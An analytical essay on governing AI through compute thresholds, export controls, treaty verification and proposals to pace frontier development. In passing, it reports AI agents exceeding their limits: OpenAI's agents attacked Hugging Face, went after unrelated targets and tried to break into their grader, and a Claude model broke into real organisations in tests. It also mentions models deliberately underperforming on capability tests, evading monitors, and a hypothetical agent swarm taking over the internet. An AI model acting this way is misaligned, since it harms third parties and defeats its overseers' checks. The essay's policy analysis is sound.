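*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, makes the standard case for regulating AI through compute. AI developers need algorithms, data and compute, and only compute depends on physical goods. An algorithm can be copied and emailed, but a chip is in one place at a time, so a government can stop it at a border or find out who owns it. Large clusters show up in electricity use and satellite images. Regulators can also count chips and the operations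 they perform, while algorithm quality has no agreed unit.

Very few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett thinks this concentration is worth protecting because inspectors would have only a few factories to watch.

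These advantages apply mainly to training. According to Barnett, training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few GPUs in a single cluster can run it. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Controls on compute are therefore much better at preventing a dangerous model from being trained than at containing one that already exists.

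### From a FLOP estimate to legal duties

Suppose a developer plans a model that uses 200 billion parameters for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, pretraining takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer can check this against its hardware:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Running 10,000 H100s at 35% of their peak speed for 80 days again gives about 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Reinforcement learning might bring the total to 3 × 10^25, which is three times the European Union's threshold but less than a third of California's.

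| | Test on the model | Test on the developer | Deadline for reporting incidents | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 FLOP | None | Depends on severity | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million, for the fuller duties | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | January 2027 |

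The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than expected for its FLOP total, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Developers of models classified this way must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also change the threshold, which *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists as still 10^25 FLOP in September. The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 are mainly about delaying the rules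 for high-risk uses of AI.

According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, California's law counts both the first training run and any fine-tuning towards its 10^26 threshold. A company that trains a model above this threshold is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally. Developers that meet only the compute test have to publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly (2025). Developers have to explain whether and how they manage risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, but they don't have to meet a particular safety standard.

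New York changed its law before it took effect. The original bill applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's. New York kept its shorter deadline for incident reports, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and supports mandatory transparency as a first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

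The United States has no federal law with a compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In June 2026 Trump issued an order asking companies to let the government examine their top models up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licence. But the same month the Commerce Department used its export control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Officials can apply such controls to any model that worries them, whatever its FLOP total, but developers can't calculate in advance whether their models will be restricted.

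### How long a threshold lasts

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026. If efficiency improves h-fold each year, the compute it needs falls to F after

years = ln(10^26 ÷ F) ÷ ln h

The table uses the slow and fast growth rates from the earlier forecast of effective compute, 3x and 6x a year. It also shows how many H100s, running at 30% of peak speed, could do the training in 100 days.

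| Compute needed | H100s for 100 days | At 3× a year | At 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 39,000 | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3,900 | January 2029 | March 2028 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 390 | February 2031 | Summer 2029 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | Spring 2035 | Early 2032 |

The computing power needed to train the capability falls below the two American thresholds immediately and below the European one within about two years. If efficiency improved 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Barnett found, it would fall below the European threshold in seven months. These dates assume that better methods help small training runs as much as large ones. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that many gains appear only at large scale, the dates in the last two rows could be much later.

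A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 61 to 528. By then most of them would be well behind the frontier. Raising the threshold would leave regulators with fewer models to oversee but exempt more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold can solve both problems for long.

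### Whom a 10^26 test catches

According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning and other later training. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model therefore misses most of a leading company's models for that year.

A rule that applies to developers could still cover Anthropic, because one model above the compute threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer. The forum member Vladimir_Nesov guessed that the Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 FLOP and that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If he is right, Anthropic would have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, but many of its models would fall outside the parts of the law that apply to individual models.

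According to LexBlog, SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a critical safety incident if the model involved is below the threshold for frontier models. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models that broke into real organisations during Anthropic's tests. If Nesov's guess is right, Anthropic would have had no duty under SB 53 to report that incident even if someone had died.

The law also has gaps unrelated to computing power. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials considered the attack to fall below SB 53's reporting threshold. The most likely reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident,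 which mostly requires death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is easy to count, since outsiders had misjudged Anthropic's totals. Until inspectors can read a company's training logs, regulators who use a compute threshold must trust the company almost as much as they would if they used a capability test.

Europe's lower threshold does better here, because a Claude model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would be well above it, and the Commission could designate a model that used less. California may move away from relying on compute. Its technology department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom presented recommendations from a separate expert group. Under these recommendations, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading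 AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and be able to order an emergency shutdown. The state has already created a register of AI auditors, though according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, no developer has to hire one yet.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies that spend very large sums on AI research and development, instead of applying a test to models. Training efficiently would not exempt such a company, because final training runs use only a small part of its research compute. Spending is also a better test than revenue, because a well-funded start-up with no product may have no revenue. But a spending test would miss a small group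 that builds on someone else's model.

### Capability that training compute misses

Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too unstable to support a fixed threshold. She cites, for example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperformed within a year. By the 6ND rule, Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23.

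Existing thresholds also ignore the compute a model uses after training. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or make many attempts. The extra inference might be too expensive for a company with millions of users, but a criminal who needs to find one flaw in one bank's software would have to pay for it only once.

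Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide improvements that don't require a better base model into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation per answer. In one experiment they cite, a model with 4 billion parameters matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by repeatedly combining and refining its own attempts. Systems gain comes from the tools and software around a model. Google's Big Sleep, for example, gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown flaw in real software. Asset gain comes from restricted material that the developer never had, such as a government's classified research on pathogens. In some cases, specialised data has improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

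All three make it harder for a developer to find out before release what its model can do. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what an attacker with given resources could get out of the model in a given time, instead of looking for its absolute limit. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in sharing responsibility with cloud companies and other firms further down the chain. Their examples still support the argument, and they want to add to the rules on models, not replace them.

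Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", leaves another gap. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters, trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, writes 500 billion tokens of worked solutions. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, this takes 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, including these solutions, takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count the computation used to generate training data, but the total is still less than a sixth of the European threshold. A law would have to count the teacher's own training or name distillation to cover the student. New York's original bill named it, for models whose compute cost more than $5 million.

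### Governing models in use

Regulators could instead oversee how people use models. Ansari assesses 20 ways to do this, from logging requests to cutting off a user's access, and finds that 15 of them rely on technology that major providers already use commercially. For example, a cloud company could check its customers' identities, as banks do. It is easier to check a customer who rents 10,000 chips for three months than one who sends thousands of short automated requests from several accounts. Reading those requests also intrudes on privacy far more than counting the FLOP in a training run.

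None of the 20 methods is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The methods that work through a cloud company also fail when people run open-weight models on their own hardware. Monitoring by cloud companies is therefore most useful against ordinary criminals who want the best models, and only while those models remain closed.

### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds for a more limited purpose, as a first filter. They want regulators to use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and to base safeguards on tests of what those models can do. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate costs very little, and a developer can't reduce its FLOP total without changing how it trains. The filter also spares universities and small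 companies whose training runs fall far below the threshold.

Filtering models by training compute can save regulators a lot of work. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, while Grok 3, the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, was only three months old. A regulator could realistically have tested a few models thoroughly, but not hundreds.

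Hooker's objection is therefore less damaging to a filter than to a rule that treats FLOP as a measure of danger. False alarms are acceptable in a filter because flagged models are only tested, but a filter fails if it misses frontier models, as a 10^26 threshold for individual models now does. A 10^25 filter still appears to work reasonably well, but it needs a second way to cover models below the threshold, as the EU has.

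### Chip export controls

Export controls act on computing power before anyone uses it. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The first rules covered chips that exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had processing power above 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 (990 × 16). Nvidia responded with the H800, which was legal to sell to China because it had the same processing power but slower links to other chips. A year after the first rules, the government dropped the requirement about links, which brought the H800 under the controls, but Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, had already bought large numbers of them.

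These controls depend on politics as well as engineering. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a stronger chip than the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

Supporters hope the controls will keep American companies far enough ahead to slow down safely. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody he asked in Washington had a clear answer about how large a lead would be enough. If that remains unclear, the controls could continue indefinitely and never lead to the caution that was meant to justify them. They also don't restrict the models that American companies train at home.

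### Checking that nobody is training

Governments that agreed to limit training would need to verify that their rivals were complying. Barnett bases his plan on a draft treaty he wrote with Aaron Scher and other colleagues in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a monitored data centre. At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about six and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not do much harm at present levels of efficiency.

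Inspectors would first have to find the chips. They could not watch only the leading AI developers, because Epoch AI estimates that together these developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Small losses matter too, because just 1% of the Google chips that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Barnett wants new chips to work only if they securely confirm their location, and wants small buyers to rent chips through the cloud instead of owning them.

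The next problem is to establish what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory. Inspectors would collect the records from a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training history that matched them. If a forbidden run uses a fraction f of the chips and inspectors check s of them, the chance of catching it is

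1 − (1 − f)^s

If a run uses 1,000 chips out of a million, checking 3,000 of the million gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that took part. Inspectors would not need to examine every chip, but the calculation assumes that the owner can't tamper with the records or keep some chips off the list.

Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder. If a treaty permits ordinary use of existing models, inspectors must be able to distinguish use from training, but a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time writing answers, just as it does for customers. If governments do not trust the monitoring at all, Barnett's last resort is to disconnect the chips and let rivals confirm that the chips have no power. That would also end the benefits of the models already running on them.

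Dean and Larsen (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would log all its computing in GPU-hours, recording the user, model and purpose, and publish totals that auditors could check. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They think additional checks could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure to cheat, but nobody has yet tried this on a company determined to evade it.

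States might refuse inspections for political reasons, especially of military data centres. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model, and they don't become ten times cheaper to build every few years, as AI models of a given capability do.

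### The closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence. Some of the changes he fears are reversible, since a government that refuses inspections today can accept them next year. Others are almost impossible to reverse, especially better algorithms and the existence of dangerous models. Researchers can't unlearn an efficient training method, and a company that deletes a dangerous model can't prove to a rival state that no copy survives, because training leaves copies on many chips.

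He admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and concludes that governments should act early. This reasoning is hard to test, because it supports early action whatever the evidence shows. It is more convincing for some of his measures than for others. Tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated would cost fairly little and leave later governments free to do nothing. But the full plan would also need to restrict research that makes AI more efficient, which would interfere with a lot of ordinary computer science. A system that lets governments switch off computing power would also give more power to whoever controls it.

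The commenter backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as a sign that it might already be too late for international agreements, because plans for them assumed that a dangerous model would need a cluster large enough to monitor. Another commenter concluded, less drastically, that secret projects are easier than planners had thought and that a pause could not last as long.

Nesov replied that everything depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods developed since are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That would require about 39,000 H100s running for 100 days and drawing about 65 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, however, matching the same model would take a tenth as many chips by the spring of 2028. Those chips would draw six or seven megawatts,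 no more than many factories do, so inspectors could no longer expect to find them from electricity use or satellite images. Inspectors would need records of where each chip went when it left the manufacturer, and would have to start keeping those records before the chips were sold.

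## Proposals to limit how fast or how far AI advances

Inspectors who track chips can learn how much computing a company does, but not how capable its models are becoming. In 2026 people inside the leading American AI companies began to call for limits on capability itself, an idea known as pacing. Pacing would slow the development of the most capable models enough for safety work to keep up. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of these companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools pacing would require. The companies have since proposed their own plans.

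### OpenAI's proposed limit

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a minimum pretraining loss and a concrete safety result. No developer would go below that loss until researchers had achieved the result, and the industry would then set the next limit. His example of such a result, in OpenAI's essay on perplexity, is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. Other tests would supplement the loss figure.

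Pachocki chose pretraining because he thinks surprising new abilities mostly come from it, no matter how much of the research AI does. He thinks AI could make a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, as it did in mathematics, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up. Loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the 2026 rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

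PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not named a first limit or a date. He also has not said how well a new monitor would have to work. That standard will be harder to settle, because researchers can test a monitor only on existing models but need to know whether it will work on models beyond the limit. They would have to extrapolate, and developers are bad at predicting what a model with lower loss will be able to do. A cautious version of the rule might let developers cross the limit in small steps and retest the monitor after each one.

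In a statement on 30 November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI may exceed people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Loss, a measure of a model's prediction error, is an odd unit for such limits. It shows how a model compares with other models, but no particular value corresponds to human intelligence. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (Buck Shlegeris and colleagues, 2022) found that people were already worse at predicting text than a small version of GPT-3.

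### Would perfect alignment be enough?

In OpenAI's statement, Altman and Brockman call for limits even if alignment succeeds completely, because people might still be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding.

Whether they are right depends on what perfect alignment includes. Most people want humanity to stay in charge of its own future. A perfectly aligned AI would share that aim, so it would stop when told to, explain its plans as well as it could and avoid steps people could not reverse. People would keep control in the ordinary sense, because they could still correct the AI and shut it down.

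But that control might not be worth much. Suppose an AI proposes a reform of the tax system that no economist can follow. The government could not tell when refusing would be a mistake, and after enough good results it would probably accept everything. Nobody would understand a vastly superhuman AI, whereas engineers and safety inspectors do understand the airliners that passengers trust. The AI would also have to settle many questions that its users had never considered, and nobody could easily check whether it had settled them as people would have wanted.

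The claim is therefore convincing about informed control, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself needs a limit. A government could let a superintelligence design drugs, which doctors can test in trials, and still leave decisions about law and war to people. A better reason for a limit is that nobody knows how to verify that an AI is perfectly aligned, and verification gets harder as the gap between the AI's abilities and its overseers' grows. Altman and Brockman set this problem aside when they assume perfect alignment.

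### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December. He agrees that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees several problems with using it to set a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

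Kaplan also cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to become less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. Developers normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would want a capable model with a high loss. If the test text is computer code, for example, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. Testers could make this harder by using secret texts of many kinds. They would still need a way to compare companies, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable. Pachocki acknowledges the problem and thinks developers can solve it if they share enough information.

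Kaplan's most serious objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining might rely more on reinforcement learning, with its risk of flawed rewards. A limit meant to make AI safer could then lead to more of the training most likely to produce misaligned agents. The size of this effect is hard to estimate. Companies already do as much reinforcement learning as they find worthwhile, but a limit would free chips and staff now used for pretraining.

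Kaplan favours a combination of measures, listed by IT之家, over a single limit on loss. Developers would use benchmark scores taken after all training, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and a new model would have to wait before it helped build its successor. These measures would be difficult to game all at once, but also difficult to turn into one fixed limit for everyone. A model that recognises a capability test could also do badly on purpose. Developers could combine the two approaches by setting limits on both loss and benchmark scores, then stopping at whichever they reached first. This could have covered both GPT-4.5 and o3.

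Loss has an advantage over the compute thresholds in current laws. A METR employee known as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, points out that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A FLOP count doesn't capture these gains, but loss reflects those made in pretraining.

### Amodei's five principles

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legal limits on AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, explains that he had not favoured a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program grading them. Amodei feared that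 in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table compares them with Anthropic's own practice, as described in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

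| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A report on each new frontier model before training or internal use, as well as before release | Has begun to assess training and internal use |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders | Tests its own models, with some outside testing |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like that of employees | Evaluators have started work |
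| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model helps build its successor | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Power to block training or use if capability passes a limit without matching safeguards | Has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks |

During the waiting period, a company could study the new model and use it for safety work, but not for research on more capable models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running out of control.

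At today's pace the wait would probably slow research moderately, because researchers could go on using the previous model. If that made them half as productive, the rule of thumb from Todd's figures implies that progress would continue at about three-quarters of its speed (0.5^0.4 ≈ 0.76). The wait would matter far more if AI could build its own successors quickly. Suppose each model needed only a week to build the next one:

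| Wait before a model may help | Generations per year |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| 14 days | 17 |
| 60 days | 5.4 |
| 90 days | 3.8 |

The rule limits the number of generations but not how much each one improves, so a developer could respond by making each improvement larger. The law would also have to define what counts as a new model. Otherwise a company could make a long series of updates, each too small to trigger the wait.

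thezvi supports independent audits and testing but doubts that they would achieve much unless someone can reject a bad result. He expects that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Anthropic has its own idea of when a government should step in. A confidential draft of its proposals would have models blocked only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*. Regulators would then have to forecast how much harm a model might do, which is much harder than measuring its loss or waiting 60 days.

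### What the companies have done, and who can check

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says the company paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. She adds that the safety testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

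Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Constantin reports that dozens of technical staff have moved from capability work to safety and security, with more than 100 others following. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, they have found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's internal systems. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

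Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But research on training methods continues during a delay, so a run that starts in January instead of November may benefit from newer ideas, which could make up some of the lost time.

Outsiders can verify very little of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in it could have legal consequences, so the delay is probably real. However, Anthropic had decided on it at least a month before Amodei presented it as an example for the industry. The company also kept launching products, including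 Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

The 14-day rule is even harder to check, because safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. Embedded evaluators with the same access as employees could help by confirming when a training run began and examining what a new model did in its first two weeks. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to embedding evaluators, but thezvi reports that neither has given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

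### What counts as capability research?

A government could also cap the compute that companies use to make models more capable. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. Any such rule must define capability research, and the obvious definitions all have serious gaps.

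A law limiting AI research could define the restricted work by its purpose, but it would then depend on what researchers said they were trying to do. If the law instead went by effect and covered all work that makes models more capable, it would include a lot of safety research. Training models on human feedback, for instance, was an important alignment technique before it helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT. The law could also go by the type of computation, restricting training but not the use of finished models. Cloud companies can often tell the two apart, but safety researchers also need to train models, and reinforcement learning is hard to distinguish from ordinary use.

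Mislabelling matters a great deal because safety research uses so little compute. In Gan's reference case, a company devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. If it relabelled a tenth of its capability research as safety work, its reported safety share would double from 5% to 10%.

### How much compute should go to safety?

Companies and researchers have proposed much larger shares than 5%. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

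Gan asks who should give up the compute, customers or capability researchers. In the model, a company takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best experts at everything. Progress depends on the square root of the compute used for capability research, so halving that compute slows progress by 29%. Each month at a high level of capability adds some risk of catastrophe, as does each advance. If H is the total of these risks,

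probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety research reduces all the risks that come after it, so it does the most good early. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and the company puts the freed compute into safety, with relatively more of it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts out more optimistic. In both cases the cumulative hazard, H, falls by almost half. Also cutting capability research lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

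This result seems to let capability researchers keep their compute, but it assumes that they will hand most of it to customers once they have finished. Delaying their work would then harm customers, though much less if the company already spends most of its compute on research. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds that taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers. These probabilities describe an assumed scenario, not the real world. The advice to start early probably depends least on the exact numbers, provided researchers already know of useful safety work to do.

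### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

A company that slows down on its own risks losing customers, investors and staff, mostly to other American companies. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei's second essay appeared. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within 48 hours. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law, so Amodei wants the government to permit such agreements. Although the companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, he warns that the public would be at risk if even one company backed out.

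An American law could bind all of these companies but not their Chinese competitors. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is 6 to 7 months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones. Chinese companies can train on the output of American models, adopt methods that have already worked and sometimes obtain secrets. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader.

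If American companies went at half speed while China kept its full pace, a lead of six and a half months would last 13 months. If half of China's progress came from following American models and slowed by the same proportion, China would advance at three-quarters of its full speed and the lead would last 26 months. The real share is unknown because nobody has seen how Chinese companies would do without American models to follow. The estimates support ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back releases would shrink it less, since Chinese developers would have fewer new models to learn from.

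Amodei wants to secure the US lead over China through stricter export controls, better protection of model weights and an end to remote access to data centres from China. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) lists three bills he supports that would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Qian doubts that a larger lead would make Americans comfortable with slowing down. Chinese models have consistently trailed on benchmarks over the past year, yet people in Washington keep saying China is about to catch up.

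The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two countries, built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. That outcome changes if the country behind fears a catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. This is a good argument for sharing evidence of dangerous incidents, and the United States and China have already set up a hotline for reporting them. A treaty would be much harder to agree on. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance, and the speed at which an AI company improves its models is at least as hard to detect.

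### Prohibition, and the case for not slowing down

Some critics consider pacing far too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s*. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025 called for a prohibition only until there was both broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable and strong public support for building it.

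Supporters of a ban argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, developing one more slowly may only postpone the disaster. Companies under commercial pressure will also tend to judge their latest safeguards good enough. People would give up less under a ban than they often assume, because they could keep using existing models, and Rodriguez argues that society has barely begun to benefit from those. But a law would have to define superintelligence in a way that developers could apply before training a model, and other countries would have to enforce the same ban.

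Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that people can build it safely. A pause that included every country would remove only the first of these reasons, so thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but thezvi sees no explanation of how the company would find that out.

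Opponents of slowing down include President Trump, who has called fear of AI a hoax and warned that strict rules would hold America back. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that the frontier is hard to pace because nobody can measure it. The programme also discusses how an 18-month pause might delay cancer cures, and the investor David Sacks's response to Amodei that product liability could be enough. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would have to pay for, but a much weaker reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they own. Amodei would keep liability alongside new rules, so that complying with the rules would not protect a careless company from a lawsuit.

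Others are more afraid of the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks the largest companies would write the rules and keep competitors out. This fear is reasonable, especially when the companies themselves propose the rules, because, as the economist George Stigler argued decades ago, industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit. It is a reason to exempt small developers and keep the companies out of the regulator's management, but a weaker reason to have no rules, since the cost of frontier training already keeps most newcomers out.

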